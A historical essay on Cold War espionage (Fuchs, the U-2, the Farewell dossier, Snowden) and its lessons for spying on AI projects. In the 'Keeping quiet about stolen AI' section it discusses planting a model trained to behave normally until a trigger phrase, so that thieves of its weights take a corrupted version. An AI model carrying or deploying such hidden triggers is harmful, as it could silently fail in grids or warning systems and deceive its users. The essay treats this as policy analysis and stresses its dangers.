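On 31 January 1950, four days after Fuchs signed his confession, Truman announced that work would continue on "the so-called hydrogen or super bomb". The decision had been under way since the Soviet test of August 1949, whose fallout American instruments detected in September. Truman at first wanted to keep the discovery secret, but his advisers persuaded him to announce it (Wellerstein, 2021, *The leak that brought the H-bomb debate out of the cold*).

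By 5 October Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, was urging his colleagues to begin an intensive effort on the hydrogen bomb. The commission's scientific advisers opposed it at the end of the month. On 13 January the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officers, argued that it would be "intolerable" for only the Soviet Union to have the weapon. Galison and Bernstein, who reconstructed the debate from government records, show that by 19 January Truman thought this argument made a lot of sense. They consider his final decision to go ahead, made in a seven-minute meeting, "virtually inevitable".

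Accounts differ on whether Truman knew about Fuchs by then. According to Oxford University Press (2013), he learned of the confession a few days before the meeting. Time's *The H-Bomb Delay* describes his three advisers tensely discussing what Fuchs might have told the Russians. It also says that one of the three, Lilienthal, voted against the bomb, but Galison and Bernstein found that he reluctantly joined a unanimous recommendation, so Time's account of the meeting needs some caution. Even if Truman did know, he had made up his mind before Fuchs confessed.

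Fuchs had a larger part in Truman's next decision, a secret order in early March for an all-out hydrogen bomb programme. Hirsch and Mathews (1990), in *The H-Bomb*, conclude that the revelations about Fuchs definitely influenced this second order. He had attended a secret conference at Los Alamos in April 1946 that reviewed everything then known about hydrogen bombs, so American officials had to assume that Moscow had been working from the same ideas for almost four years.

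The ideas turned out to be useless. Within months, new calculations showed that the 1946 design would need enormous quantities of tritium, a rare and expensive form of hydrogen, and that the reaction would probably die out even then. Hans Bethe, who had led theoretical work at Los Alamos during the war, wrote in a secret history in 1952 that "every important point of the 1946 thermonuclear program had been wrong". Soviet scientists who relied on Fuchs's information would have wasted their time. The Americans knew quite accurately which secrets they had lost, but they overestimated the danger because they still thought the ideas would work.

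There may also have been a chance for restraint, unrelated to Fuchs. In October 1949, two of the scientific advisers, Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, suggested that the United States invite other countries to join it in a pledge not to build the hydrogen bomb. Either side could have detected a test by the other without sending inspectors. McGeorge Bundy, later President Kennedy's national security adviser, argued in The New York Review of Books that the proposal may have been a great missed opportunity. Nobody developed it or put it to Truman, and the debate had ended by the time Fuchs confessed.

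### Britain pays for Fuchs

Fuchs's arrest did its clearest diplomatic damage to Britain. By March 1949 the British ambassador had heard from at least six American sources that Washington might soon be ready for broad talks on atomic energy, according to the Truman Library's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1949). In July leading members of Congress agreed to negotiations if they could approve the result. The Soviet test made Britain keener on a deal, and it asked for complete collaboration, including on weapons. Arneson told Johnson that when "the Fuchs affair hit the fan", an agreement with Britain and Canada was very close.

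The three governments suspended the talks. Some members of Congress predicted new resistance to sharing anything, and Senator Eugene Millikin said the country would have to "take an inventory to see if we have any secrets left". Acheson, by then Secretary of State, later wrote that the talks went into "a deep freezer from which they did not emerge in my time". Americans put much of the blame on British vetting, though their own was hardly better. In a note written on 3 February, now in the Truman Library (1950), Acheson recorded that Fuchs had been back in the United States in 1947 for meetings at the Atomic Energy Commission, and that nobody had told the FBI.

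The talks might have failed even without Fuchs. Arneson also remembered that some in Congress were violently opposed, and that the negotiators were "stumbling over our own feet". The Americans wanted Britain to build most of its bombs in Canada, and the British refused. Brown thinks a joint programme was unlikely from the start.

Some cooperation also continued. The modus vivendi was an informal arrangement from January 1948 under which the countries divided up uranium ore and exchanged information in nine fields. Arneson's memorandum, which probably dates from late 1953, describes it as still in force, with exchanges continuing on a smaller scale than Britain wanted. Brown writes that the confession ended the arrangement, but Arneson is probably the better witness because he was handling the matter at the time.

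Britain then waited until 1958 for full nuclear cooperation, a delay too long to blame on one spy. Bruno Pontecorvo, another Harwell physicist, disappeared to the Soviet Union in October 1950. Donald Maclean, who had been in charge of atomic affairs at the British embassy in Washington from 1944 to 1948, defected in 1951. Nunn May's early release caused further irritation. Congress amended the McMahon Act in 1951 to allow more cooperation with Canada, and again in 1954 so that the United States could tell NATO allies about the general characteristics of its weapons.

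The final change came after Sputnik made Americans feel vulnerable in late 1957. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan wrote to President Eisenhower proposing that they pool their efforts, and the two countries signed a defence agreement the following year. By then Britain had tested its own bombs and had more to offer. There is little sign that anyone had forgotten the spies, and the United States seems to have resumed sharing nuclear secrets because it needed the help.

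The exposures may have done more damage between allies than between enemies, partly because the allies had more to lose. Washington and Moscow had no joint atomic programme to suspend, and by 1950 they were barely cooperating on anything. The damage between the allies was also narrow. *What's the Context? (2020)*, an article by British government historians, notes that the fundamentals of the Anglo-American relationship remained solid, including in intelligence. In March 1946, about a month after the Gouzenko story broke, the two countries had signed a secret agreement to share intercepted communications.

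### The shock at home

Domestic politics did much to turn the exposures into lasting policy. Truman ordered loyalty checks on federal employees in March 1947, after Republicans had won control of Congress in a campaign that accused his administration of being soft on communism. Gouzenko's revelations were part of the background, as were those of Elizabeth Bentley, an American who had confessed to running spies for Moscow. On 9 February 1950, a week after Fuchs's arrest, Senator Joseph McCarthy claimed to have a list of communists in the State Department. McCarthy could also draw on the case of Alger Hiss, a former American diplomat whom a jury had convicted less than three weeks earlier of lying about his contacts with a Soviet spy.

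The Fuchs case led to the trial of Julius and Ethel Rosenberg. Fuchs's confession helped the FBI find his courier, Harry Gold. Gold led the FBI to David Greenglass, a machinist at Los Alamos, and Greenglass named his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg. At the trial in March 1951, Greenglass testified against Julius and his sister Ethel. The judge sentenced the Rosenbergs to death and told them that, by giving the Russians the bomb years early, they had already caused the war in Korea. Both died in the electric chair in June 1953.

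Greenglass supplied material that included part of a plutonium bomb's trigger, but it was minor compared with what Fuchs supplied. Fuchs served nine years in prison. The most the British court could give him was 14, because the Soviet Union had been an ally when he spied for it. Hall, who had also handed over the design of the plutonium bomb, never stood trial. He did not confess when the FBI questioned him, and the US government was unwilling to reveal in court that it could read Soviet cables. It let him go and said nothing publicly until 1995, so one of the most damaging thefts of the period caused no diplomatic quarrel.

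## The U-2 shot down in 1960: spying both governments already knew about

The Soviet government knew from the start that American spy planes were flying over its territory, but between 1956 and 1960 it largely kept this to itself. The CIA's U-2 photographed Soviet airfields, shipyards and missile ranges from about 70,000 feet, higher than Soviet fighters could fly, so the Soviets could not stop the flights. In May 1960 they shot down a U-2 and told the world, and a summit meeting of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France collapsed on its first day.

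### Four years of protests

The Americans hoped Soviet radar would miss the planes. In *The U-2 Program*, Alexander Orlov writes from his experience as a Soviet air-defence officer that radar tracked the first flight over the Soviet Union, on 4 July 1956, and the four that followed within a week. Moscow sent a protest note on 10 July. A CIA document posted by The Black Vault, a website that collects declassified files, records another protest in March 1958, after a flight from Japan.

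The protests achieved little. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, later told the American ambassador, Llewellyn Thompson, that his government had stopped complaining because Washington denied everything, according to Thompson's report in the U.S. Department of State's *FRUS, 1958-60*, a collection of official documents. *U-2 Overflights and the Capture of Francis Gary Powers, 1960*, by the department's historians, gives another reason: publicity would have drawn attention to the Soviet Union's inability to shoot the planes down. Khrushchev later said he had meant to raise the matter privately while staying with President Eisenhower at Camp David in September 1959, but had become apprehensive.

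Moscow resented this spying but had come to expect it. On 9 April 1960 a U-2 spent more than six hours over Soviet territory, including a nuclear test site and the main missile range. Khrushchev was furious with his own armed forces, and many officers were punished, according to Orlov. But he did not mention the flight in public until May, and preparations for the Paris summit continued.

### May 1960

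In late April Eisenhower allowed one more flight before the summit. Early on 1 May, a Soviet national holiday, Francis Gary Powers took off from Peshawar in Pakistan and headed for Norway. A missile exploded behind the plane near Sverdlovsk, in the Urals, and Powers parachuted to the ground. The Soviet gunners did not realize at first that they had hit the plane, and another battery shot down a Soviet fighter.

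American officials assumed that neither the pilot nor the equipment had survived. On 3 May NASA announced that a weather research plane had gone missing in Turkey. On 5 May Khrushchev told the Soviet parliament that his forces had shot down an American plane, but kept quiet about the pilot. The State Department suggested that the pilot might have fainted from lack of oxygen while the plane flew on across the border. That evening a Soviet deputy foreign minister let slip at a reception that his colleagues were still questioning the pilot. Thompson cabled Washington at once, but the administration had already decided to keep to its story. On 6 May a State Department spokesman said that no American plane had ever deliberately violated Soviet airspace.

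On 7 May Khrushchev announced that Powers was alive and had confessed. He displayed photographs from the plane's camera and described a poisoned pin the pilot had carried. According to CQ Almanac's *U-2 Incident Wrecks Paris Summit Meeting* (1960), he said he had held this back "to see what the Americans would invent". The State Department conceded that a spy flight had probably taken place, but said nobody in Washington had authorized it. Two days later Secretary of State Christian Herter admitted that the President had given a general order for such surveillance. On 11 May Eisenhower took full responsibility and called intelligence work "a distasteful but vital necessity".

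The next day he privately ordered an end to the U-2 flights and to anything else Moscow might find provocative, but he did not tell the Soviets. Khrushchev reached Paris on 14 May and promised to do his best to make the conference a success. On 15 May he gave the French president, Charles de Gaulle, his conditions. The United States would have to condemn the flights, punish those responsible and promise not to repeat them.

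Khrushchev read out the same demands when the four leaders met on 16 May. Eisenhower replied that the flights had stopped and would not resume, but refused to apologize. Khrushchev proposed postponing the conference for six to eight months, when Eisenhower would be leaving office or already out of it, and withdrew Eisenhower's invitation to visit the Soviet Union. Khrushchev stayed away on 17 May, and the conference ended.

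### What the collapse cost

Eisenhower had planned to tour the Soviet Union from 10 to 19 June. In February Khrushchev had told an American visitor that the President could go anywhere he liked, including the naval base at Sevastopol, and that he hoped Eisenhower would bring his grandchildren. No American president went to Moscow until Richard Nixon went in 1972.

American, British and Soviet negotiators had been discussing a nuclear test ban in Geneva since 1958. Khrushchev said on 18 May that these talks would continue, and they did, but they produced no treaty before Eisenhower left office. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the three countries did not agree to ban all but underground tests until 1963. Separate talks on general disarmament broke down in June 1960, which CQ Almanac attributes partly to the strain over the U-2. Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky,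 later wrote that the President thought the "stupid U-2 mess" had ruined his efforts to end the Cold War.

That may overstate what the Paris summit could have achieved. In April Eisenhower had hoped for little more than an easing of tension, and the two sides were far apart on Berlin. The United States also escaped formal condemnation when the UN Security Council rejected a Soviet resolution against the flights by seven votes to two. America's allies were more nervous, since Khrushchev had threatened to strike the bases the planes used, and Norway announced that future reconnaissance flights would need special approval.

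### Why Khrushchev walked out

The intrusion explains Khrushchev's anger better than it explains the summit's collapse. Thompson thought he was "really offended and angry", and Orlov says that Soviet leaders saw a flight on a national holiday, so close to the summit, as a deliberate provocation. But a U-2 had spent longer over Soviet territory three weeks earlier, and Khrushchev had still meant to go to Paris. On 1 May he gained a pilot and a wreck to show, so publicity that would previously have exposed Soviet weakness now demonstrated Soviet strength.

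The false cover story made the Americans look foolish as well as dishonest. Eisenhower later told congressional leaders that it would have been a good idea to "count to ten" before issuing it. But Khrushchev did not ask for an apology for the lie. The Wilson Center's *Transcript of the Conversation between N.S. Khrushchev and the President* (1960), a Soviet record of his meeting with de Gaulle, shows that he dismissed the weather story as preposterous and spent much more time on what Eisenhower had said since. The lie mattered mostly because its failure forced Eisenhower to choose between accepting responsibility and appearing not to control his own government.

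There is better evidence that Eisenhower's public admission was the main problem. At a reception full of diplomats on 9 May, Khrushchev had asked what one could think of a government in which such an operation could happen without permission, which left Eisenhower room to blame a subordinate. Thompson had recommended denying, if possible, that the President knew of the flight. Senator William Fulbright later told Eisenhower that a disavowal would have been wiser. Eisenhower agreed that Khrushchev had tried to give him "an out", but said he was responsible himself. The U.S. Department of State's historians believe that Khrushchev would have continued with the summit if Eisenhower had denied knowing about the flights and the United States had apologized.

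Khrushchev's argument to de Gaulle supports them. He accepted that every country gathers intelligence, but said "there are limits to what is permissible", and asked how he could negotiate with a government that had made flights over his country its official policy. If he had met Eisenhower as though nothing had happened, he would have seemed to accept that the Americans had a right to fly there. Eisenhower could have weakened this argument by announcing his order of 12 May as soon as he gave it. That might not have been enough, since when Khrushchev heard the news on 16 May, he complained that Eisenhower's promise did not bind the next president.

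Others thought Khrushchev was looking for an excuse to leave the summit. At the opening session, de Gaulle reminded him that he had twice confirmed, since the shootdown, that the conference should go ahead. "You knew everything then that you know now," de Gaulle told him, according to *General de Gaulle In Action* (1974) by Vernon Walters, who went to Paris with Eisenhower. Thompson had warned on 7 May that Khrushchev might have given up hope of progress on Berlin and be preparing the Soviet public for a crisis. In the U.S. Department of State's documents, the editors state that Khrushchev exploited the incident to sabotage the summit.

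Khrushchev also had critics at home. In January he had announced a cut of more than a million men in the armed forces, and he told Thompson that he had needed all his authority to persuade the military. In Paris he said that the affair deeply involved Soviet internal politics, something the American diplomat Charles Bohlen had never heard said at such a meeting. The defence minister, Marshal Malinovsky, stayed beside him throughout. Robert Amory of the CIA doubted that Khrushchev faced serious opposition in Moscow. But in 1969, after losing power, Khrushchev told a visiting American doctor, A. McGehee Harvey, that he had never regained full control after the shootdown.

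Khrushchev probably did not want a pretext for a crisis over Berlin, since he did not use the incident as one. He went to East Berlin on 20 May and said that it made sense to wait for another conference. De Gaulle's objection is also weaker than it sounds, because Khrushchev may have come to Paris expecting an apology. Walters thought that the Soviets had gambled on getting one and did not know what to do when it did not come. The most likely explanation is that Khrushchev had staked his reputation on Eisenhower's goodwill, and could not be seen to accept the flights once Eisenhower had defended them in public. He learned almost nothing new about American spying from the exposure, but it forced him to respond to the spying in front of his generals and the rest of the world.

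### How spying from orbit became acceptable

The United States kept photographing the Soviet Union after the U-2 flights over it ended. In August 1960, the month a Soviet court sentenced Powers to ten years, the United States recovered the first film from a spy satellite in its secret CORONA programme. Richelson (2007) notes in *Secrecy and U.S. Satellite Reconnaissance, 1958-1976* that this one-day mission photographed more of the Soviet Union than the U-2 had in four years.

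De Gaulle had already raised the subject in Paris. When Khrushchev pointed at the ceiling as he denounced the American planes, de Gaulle remarked that a new Soviet satellite had crossed France 18 times the day before without his permission. In Walters's account, Khrushchev swore that the satellite carried no cameras, but Eisenhower recalled in his memoirs that Khrushchev said he objected only to aircraft and that anyone was free to photograph the Soviet Union from a satellite.

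If Khrushchev did say that, his government soon took another view. It called satellite photography espionage and in 1962 proposed that the UN declare the practice incompatible with the peaceful use of space. The Americans argued that space, like the high seas, was free to all, and that looking down from it was no more illegal than looking at a coast from a ship. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Surveillance from Space* reports that a senior Pentagon official, Donald Quarles, had once said that the United States would not object to Soviet surveillance satellites.

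American officials disagreed about how much to admit about their spy satellites. Richard Leghorn, whose company built CORONA's camera, argued in 1959 that secrecy made the satellites look like espionage, which was the worst way to present them when defending their use. An intelligence estimate of August 1960 warned that admitting to the programme would compel the Soviet Union to react. After the U-2 affair, the government adopted the second view. Under a policy recorded in the U.S. Department of State's *Record of Action at the 502d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1962), officials were to defend observation from space in principle without publicly disclosing the extent or effectiveness of the American programme. They were to share selected information privately with certain allies and neutral countries. They were also to avoid the word "reconnaissance" where they could, and to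 spread the idea that attacking another country's satellite in peacetime was illegal. The government did not officially admit that it had spy satellites until 1978.

Because of this silence, Moscow had nothing it needed to answer. Soviet interests were also changing. The Soviet Union had been flying its own spy satellites since 1962, and in 1963 it dropped its demand for a ban. In 1964 Khrushchev offered to show William Benton, a former American senator, pictures that Soviet satellites had taken of American bases.

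Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev turned this tolerance into a formal promise in Moscow on 26 May 1972. They signed a treaty limiting defences against missiles and an interim agreement freezing the number of launchers for long-range missiles. In both, each side promised not to interfere with the other's "national technical means of verification", and not to deliberately hide what the agreements limited. Neither text defined the phrase, but it mainly meant satellites. The Soviet Union had tested anti-satellite weapons before 1972, and despite the promise it resumed testing in 1976.

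### Watching and copying

National Reconnaissance (2012), a journal from the American agency that runs the country's spy satellites, credits the CORONA satellites with an exact count of Soviet ballistic missiles. In 1967 President Lyndon Johnson said that space photography had shown earlier American guesses to be far too high, and that the country had been building things it did not need. A photograph of a missile silo helps an enemy aim at it but does not show how to build the missile, whereas Fuchs's reports explained how to build a bomb. Each superpower could therefore let the other watch without giving away its technology, and benefited if the other stopped overestimating its strength. The negotiators of 1972 limited launchers partly because each side could count them by satellite.

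Like satellites, the U-2 only observed, but the Paris summit still collapsed after one was shot down. So the harmlessness of observation doesn't fully explain why satellites were tolerated. It also helped that satellites had no pilot to put on trial and did not enter anyone's airspace, that both sides had them, and that neither government boasted about them.

Some spying on AI projects could meet the same conditions. Satellites can photograph data centres, power lines and cooling equipment, and analysts can use the images to estimate how many chips a site might hold. States already tolerate this kind of observation, and it copies nothing. But it reveals much less than a count of missile silos did. Two similar buildings could contain very different projects, depending on the methods used and on how many of the chips are training new models rather than running existing ones for customers.

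To learn how capable an unreleased model is, a spy would need to get closer, which makes watching hard to separate from copying. Test results alone would show a rival's progress without its methods. But an intruder who can read them is already inside the company's network and may be close to reaching the code and weights, and an employee who reports the scores probably also knows how colleagues achieved them. Access to the model itself would give a more reliable answer, but would also allow distillation.

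Proposals to use spying to police AI projects are therefore strongest when they rely on satellites. A leading AI state would give up very little by promising not to interfere with satellites. But if it promised to tolerate hackers who claimed to be reading only test results, its models would be open to theft, and it is hard to imagine a government agreeing to that.

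## The Farewell dossier, 1981 to 1983: answering technology theft in secret

In 1981 France and the United States learned how much Western technology the Soviet Union was stealing. Unlike Moscow, which had said little about the U-2 flights because it could not stop them, they kept quiet because the Soviets did not know the theft had been discovered. Neither government publicly accused the Soviet Union for almost two years, and during that time the United States reportedly fed the thieves faulty goods.

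### Vetrov's documents

By 1970 the Soviet Union was well behind the West in computers and electronics. That year the KGB set up Directorate T to collect foreign science and technology, with a network of officers abroad called Line X. *Duping the Soviets*, a 1996 article by Gus Weiss in the CIA's journal, describes a Soviet visitor to Boeing who put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples. Weiss handled technology exports on the staff of the National Security Council, which advises the president. In 1974 he had led a study that persuaded President Nixon to ban the sale of the largest computers to the Soviet Union. By his account, the ban left Line X to obtain through spying what Soviet engineers could not design themselves.

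Vladimir Vetrov, an engineer in Directorate T, evaluated what Line X sent home. While he was serving in Paris in the 1960s, a French electronics executive had helped him hide a drunken car crash. In 1980 Vetrov contacted the executive and offered to spy for France. He passed on secrets by swapping shopping baskets in a Moscow market with the wife of a French military attaché (Oleson, 2024, *Farewell Dossier*). He never asked for money, but he insisted on working for the DST, the domestic counterintelligence service, because he thought the KGB had penetrated France's foreign intelligence service.

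The DST gave him the codename Farewell. Between April 1981 and February 1982 he supplied about 4,000 documents, which named more than 200 Line X officers and gave over 100 leads to the people they had recruited. Weiss concluded that Line X had obtained two-thirds to three-quarters of what Moscow had asked for, including material on radar, computers and semiconductors. The documents also listed what Moscow still wanted.

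President François Mitterrand told Ronald Reagan about Vetrov privately at an economic summit in Ottawa on 19 July 1981. Mitterrand had just brought Communist ministers into the French government, which worried Washington. CF2R (2009), a French centre for research on intelligence, considers the affair's political effects more important than its operational ones because it preserved American trust in France. Unlike the discovery of Fuchs, which had stopped atomic talks between allies, this one brought two allies closer, since France had reported the leak and was not its source.

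### Using the shopping list

Expelling the officers whom Vetrov had named would have disrupted the thefts, but it would also have alerted the KGB that somebody had talked while Vetrov was still in Moscow. According to Oleson, some officials at the start wanted to expel the officers, but only after identifying the KGB's sources in Western companies.

Tightening export controls revealed less about what the West knew of the theft, because the West already restricted exports. Since 1949 the United States and its allies had used a committee called CoCom to agree on which goods to keep from communist countries. The CIA and the Pentagon now set up groups to study the losses and find ways to prevent more. Weiss credits Vetrov's reports with the emphasis on technology in Reagan's directive on Soviet policy of January 1983. But the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and martial law in Poland had already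 given Washington strong reasons to restrict trade, so it is hard to say how much the dossier contributed to the tighter controls.

The dossier did not produce agreement among the allies. In 1982 the United States tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment for a new gas pipeline from Siberia. Although France had provided the dossier, it ordered its companies to honour their contracts.

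In January 1982, Weiss proposed a more ambitious plan to William Casey, the director of the CIA. The Americans knew what Line X was looking for, so they could supply altered versions that would seem genuine on arrival and fail later. Weiss thought the plan would work even if a double agent revealed it, because the Soviets would then distrust everything Line X had collected. Reagan approved it. Weiss writes that altered computer chips got into Soviet military equipment, that defective plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory, and that the Pentagon planted misleading information about stealth aircraft.

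This account comes from Weiss, who thought of the plan, and parts of it are doubtful. He says the Soviet space shuttle was a design NASA had rejected, but it closely resembled the shuttle NASA built, and it made a successful uncrewed flight in 1988. Weiss also says the Soviets never detected the deception, but his former colleague Thomas Reed says they discovered it in 1985 and no longer knew which of their equipment to trust. If Weiss is right, the plan never produced the general distrust that was supposed to be its greatest strength.

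Soviet evidence might settle the matter, but little has appeared. AASSDN's *Quelles conséquences géopolitiques de l'affaire Farewell*, a French account of a conference on the Farewell affair, reports that the organizers looked for a Russian historian or witness to discuss the consequences of the case but found nobody. A deception programme probably existed, since the magazine Aviation Week described parts of it in 1986, but nobody has measured the damage.

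### The disputed pipeline explosion

The most famous story about the programme is also the least reliable. In *Tech sabotage during the Cold War*, an extract from his memoirs, Reed (2004) says that the KGB tried to steal software for controlling gas pipelines from a Canadian supplier, and that American intelligence doctored it first. The software ran normally for a while, then changed pump speeds and valve settings until the pressure was more than the pipeline's welds could take. Reed calls the result "the most monumental nonnuclear explosion and fire ever seen from space". He says American air defence officers feared a missile launch until Weiss told his colleagues not to worry.

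Reed was not involved in the operation and relied on unpublished notes by Weiss, who died a few months before the memoirs came out. Weiss's 1996 article mentions flawed turbines on a gas pipeline, but neither software nor an explosion. According to The Moscow Times' *CIA Sabotage 'Helped Crush Soviet Economy'*, Reed told a reporter that the CIA had approved publication, but that shows only that the agency did not object. A research institute that publishes declassified documents acknowledged on its blog, Unredacted, that it had found no government records of the explosion (*Agent Farewell and the Siberian Pipeline Explosion*, 2013).

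Vasily Pchelintsev, who ran the KGB office in the Siberian region of Tyumen in 1982, remembered only one gas explosion there that year. He says in The Moscow Times' *KGB Veteran Denies CIA Caused '82 Blast* that it happened in April, on a line supplying the city of Chelyabinsk. Builders had laid the pipe without weights to hold it down in the marsh or a bend to let it expand and contract. It rose out of the ground on a warm day, shrank and snapped in the cold night, and set fire to a second pipe 12 metres away. Workers repaired both in a day.

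A former KGB officer has an obvious motive to deny that the CIA fooled his service, but the dates also count against Reed's account. Reagan approved the plan only in January 1982, the shipments took a few months to begin, and Reed said in an interview quoted by Oleson that the software ran for another four or five months before the fault took effect. The software therefore could not have caused an explosion in April. Reed put the explosion in the summer, and Unredacted puts it around Halloween. The export pipeline in Reed's story was still under construction in 1982, and deliveries to Western Europe through it began only in 1984. The explosion probably did not happen as he describes.

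Reed argues more convincingly that Moscow would have stayed silent about sabotaged goods because complaining would have meant admitting that it had stolen them. He compares this to Moscow's silence about the U-2 flights.

### France goes public

By 1983 there was less to gain from keeping the secret. In February 1982 Vetrov had stabbed his mistress and killed a fellow KGB officer in Moscow, apparently for personal reasons. He went to prison, and the KGB later discovered his spying. Oleson attributes the discovery to a careless letter Vetrov wrote to his wife. Weiss and Oleson both date his execution to 1983, but Riehle (2023), in *Soviet and Russian Diplomatic Expulsions*, gives 1985. If Riehle is right, Vetrov was alive in a Soviet prison when France acted. Riehle also writes that early official statements tried to protect Vetrov by implying that the information came from another KGB officer,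 who had defected in 1982.

France expelled 47 Soviet diplomats, journalists and trade officials on 5 April 1983. They included the head of the KGB in Paris and the bureau chief of Tass, the Soviet news agency, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *French patience snapped by Soviet snooping on high-tech industries and military bases*. According to Time's *France humiliates Moscow by expelling 47 Soviet officials*, Mitterrand had held an official report on Soviet spying for more than three months, whereas his predecessor would have quietly removed a few of the worst offenders.

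Casey had sent his deputy to brief NATO governments on Line X, and France had also passed on names. Within weeks nine other countries, including the United States, West Germany and Japan, expelled nearly 150 more Soviet officers. Riehle shows that Soviet technology collection recovered, contrary to Weiss's claim that it "would not recover". In 1991 two KGB officers defected and revealed that the service had replaced the officers it lost and rebuilt the network. The expulsions seem to have disrupted Soviet collection for a few years at most.

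### A small diplomatic bill

Tass called the French decision "absolutely arbitrary". The Christian Science Monitor's *Soviets blast French expulsion of officials* reported that foreign diplomats in Moscow expected the Soviet Union to expel some French officials soon. It never did, and Time later wrote that Moscow "chose not to retaliate at all".

Moscow did not retaliate for France's larger expulsion, but that same week it retaliated against Britain for a smaller one. Britain had expelled three Soviet intelligence officers on 31 March. According to a letter in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Expulsion of Soviet Intelligence Officers* (1983), Moscow responded on 8 April by expelling a British assistant air attaché and the Financial Times correspondent.

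There are several plausible reasons for Moscow's restraint. Relations with France had been cool since Mitterrand's election in 1981, but the French foreign minister's visit to Moscow earlier in 1983 had begun to repair them. The French government also included Communists loyal to Moscow, and a larger quarrel might have forced them out. An American assessment of 1984, quoted by Riehle, found that Moscow was less likely to retaliate when an expulsion rested on hard evidence and the host government did not publicize it. France had publicized its expulsions, but it had hard evidence and could have embarrassed the Soviet government further by releasing the documents.

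French newspapers and television did publish some of them in the spring of 1985. The Soviet embassy denounced "a campaign of slander" and warned that further articles could endanger economic talks. The Washington Post's *Soviets Angry at French Leak* (1985) reported that the talks opened on schedule anyway and that French complaints about the trade deficit dominated them. It attributed the earlier strain between the two countries mainly to French support for new American missiles in Western Europe.

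By then Mitterrand had visited Moscow, in June 1984, only 14 months after the expulsions. He spoke bluntly there about Afghanistan and human rights, and the editorial *No Gains In Moscow* judged that the visit achieved little politically. Still, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev visited France in 1985. The expulsions seem to have led to a year or so of colder relations at most, and even that is hard to separate from the effects of the quarrel over missiles.

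Mitterrand's own suspicions lasted longer. He came to believe that Vetrov had been an American plant, meant to test whether France would share the material or, in CF2R's version, to tie France to NATO. In 1985 he removed the head of the DST. No public record existed that could have reassured him, which is one drawback of handling a case in secret.

### Britain in 1971, and later expulsions

Britain had acted against a larger group of Soviet officials in September 1971, expelling 90 and barring another 15 from returning. Three weeks earlier, Oleg Lyalin, a KGB officer who chose sabotage targets for use in a war, had defected in London. The CIA believed that the British government had planned the expulsions for months and that Lyalin had strengthened its resolve.

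Moscow replied in October by expelling four diplomats and a businessman and barring ten former embassy staff. British officials saw this as the least Moscow could do, according to the Military Intelligence Museum. A contemporary press report, *'Face-Saving' Expulsions*, noted that Moscow had spared the diplomats who handled political relations and was hiding the number of expelled Russians from its own public. Alec Douglas-Home, the foreign secretary who had ordered Britain's expulsions, visited Moscow in December 1973. Britain's quarrel therefore lasted somewhat longer than France's, but its relations with Moscow had been poor since the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968.

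| Expulsions | Soviet officials expelled or barred | Soviet response |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, September 1971 | 105 | 5 expelled, 10 barred |
| Britain, March 1983 | 3 | 2 expelled |
| France, April 1983 | 47 | None |
| Britain, September 1985 | 31 | 31 expelled |
| France, early 1986 | 4 | 4 expelled |

Riehle writes that the Soviet Union almost always answered expulsions by expelling an equal number of people. That fits 1985 and 1986 well, but not 1971 or 1983, so a government planning a mass expulsion could not have been sure how Moscow would respond. *France Expels 4 Russians and Moscow Retaliates* (Bernstein, 1986) reported that Moscow retaliated within hours when France expelled four officials in 1986, but a French official still expected no harm to relations. Later that year the United States expelled 80 Soviet officials in several rounds, and Gorbachev told his colleagues, "We cannot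 let this hostile action go unanswered." The two countries signed a major treaty on nuclear missiles in December 1987.

### Keeping quiet about stolen AI

A government that discovered a theft of model weights and told nobody would have time to find out how the thieves got in, who was helping them and which other companies they had reached, before the thieves had any reason to change their methods.

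Deception would be harder than it was in 1982. Line X was working through a long list, so the Americans could tamper with the next delivery. A thief who has copied a model's weights needs nothing more until a better model appears, so the victim would have to prepare a flawed version of that one and leave it where the thief would look. In other respects AI suits this kind of deception, because a developer can train a model to behave normally until it meets a particular phrase or situation, much as the altered chips were supposed to pass inspection. Lohn noted that Chinese leaders already have grounds to fear hidden triggers in foreign models, so suspicion may have some of the same effect even if nobody has tampered with the model.

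Silence also leaves other targets exposed. France and the United States reduced this problem by privately warning allied governments. But AI weights belong to companies, which have no particular reason to look for the same intruder unless they are warned, and warning many companies would make a leak likely. A victim that never objects also does nothing to establish that stealing weights is unacceptable. If it accuses the thief years later, when that suits its policy, the thief can reasonably ask why it tolerated the earlier thefts.

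The danger is greatest if the deception works, because the victim cannot choose where the thief installs the corrupted model. It might end up helping to run a power grid or a military warning system. The thief might also release it publicly, and the victim's allies might build products on it. If the model failed, the thief could mistake the failure for an attack. The victim would know the real cause but could not warn anyone without admitting that it had corrupted the model.

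## The Snowden disclosures of 2013: spying on friends

On 5 June 2013, newspapers began publishing articles based on secret documents that Edward Snowden had copied while working as a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. The United States could not control the timing, whereas it and France had chosen when to reveal the Farewell case. The articles continued for more than a year and described American spying on rivals, friendly governments and millions of ordinary people. Allied governments had to respond in public to spying that their own services had often suspected and sometimes helped to carry out.

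### Germany and the Chancellor's phone

Germany was in an election campaign that summer, and the reports of mass surveillance caused an outcry. On 5 August German officials went to Washington to seek an agreement that the two countries would not spy on each other. A week later Ronald Pofalla, who ran Chancellor Angela Merkel's office, announced that the Americans had offered one. According to a newspaper investigation that the German broadcaster DW summarized in *Merkel knew 'no spy' agreement with the NSA was a no-go* (2015), the Americans had only agreed to consider it, and Merkel had known this since 7 August.

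Merkel won the election in September. In October her government received information that the NSA might be monitoring her mobile phone. She complained to President Barack Obama by telephone on 23 October, and her foreign minister summoned the American ambassador the next day. According to the German government's *Data Monitoring*, Pofalla said that if the report was true, it put everything the NSA had told Germany in recent months in a different light. Even officials who assumed that the Americans listened to foreign leaders now had a reason to doubt the assurances they had just received.

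In January 2014 Obama ordered the NSA to stop monitoring the leaders of close allies unless there was a compelling security reason. He did not give Germany the no-spy agreement it wanted, and nine months of talks had produced nothing binding by the time Merkel visited the White House on 2 May. With her beside him, Obama said that the United States had no blanket no-spy agreement with any country, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S., Germany fail to reach surveillance agreement* (2014).

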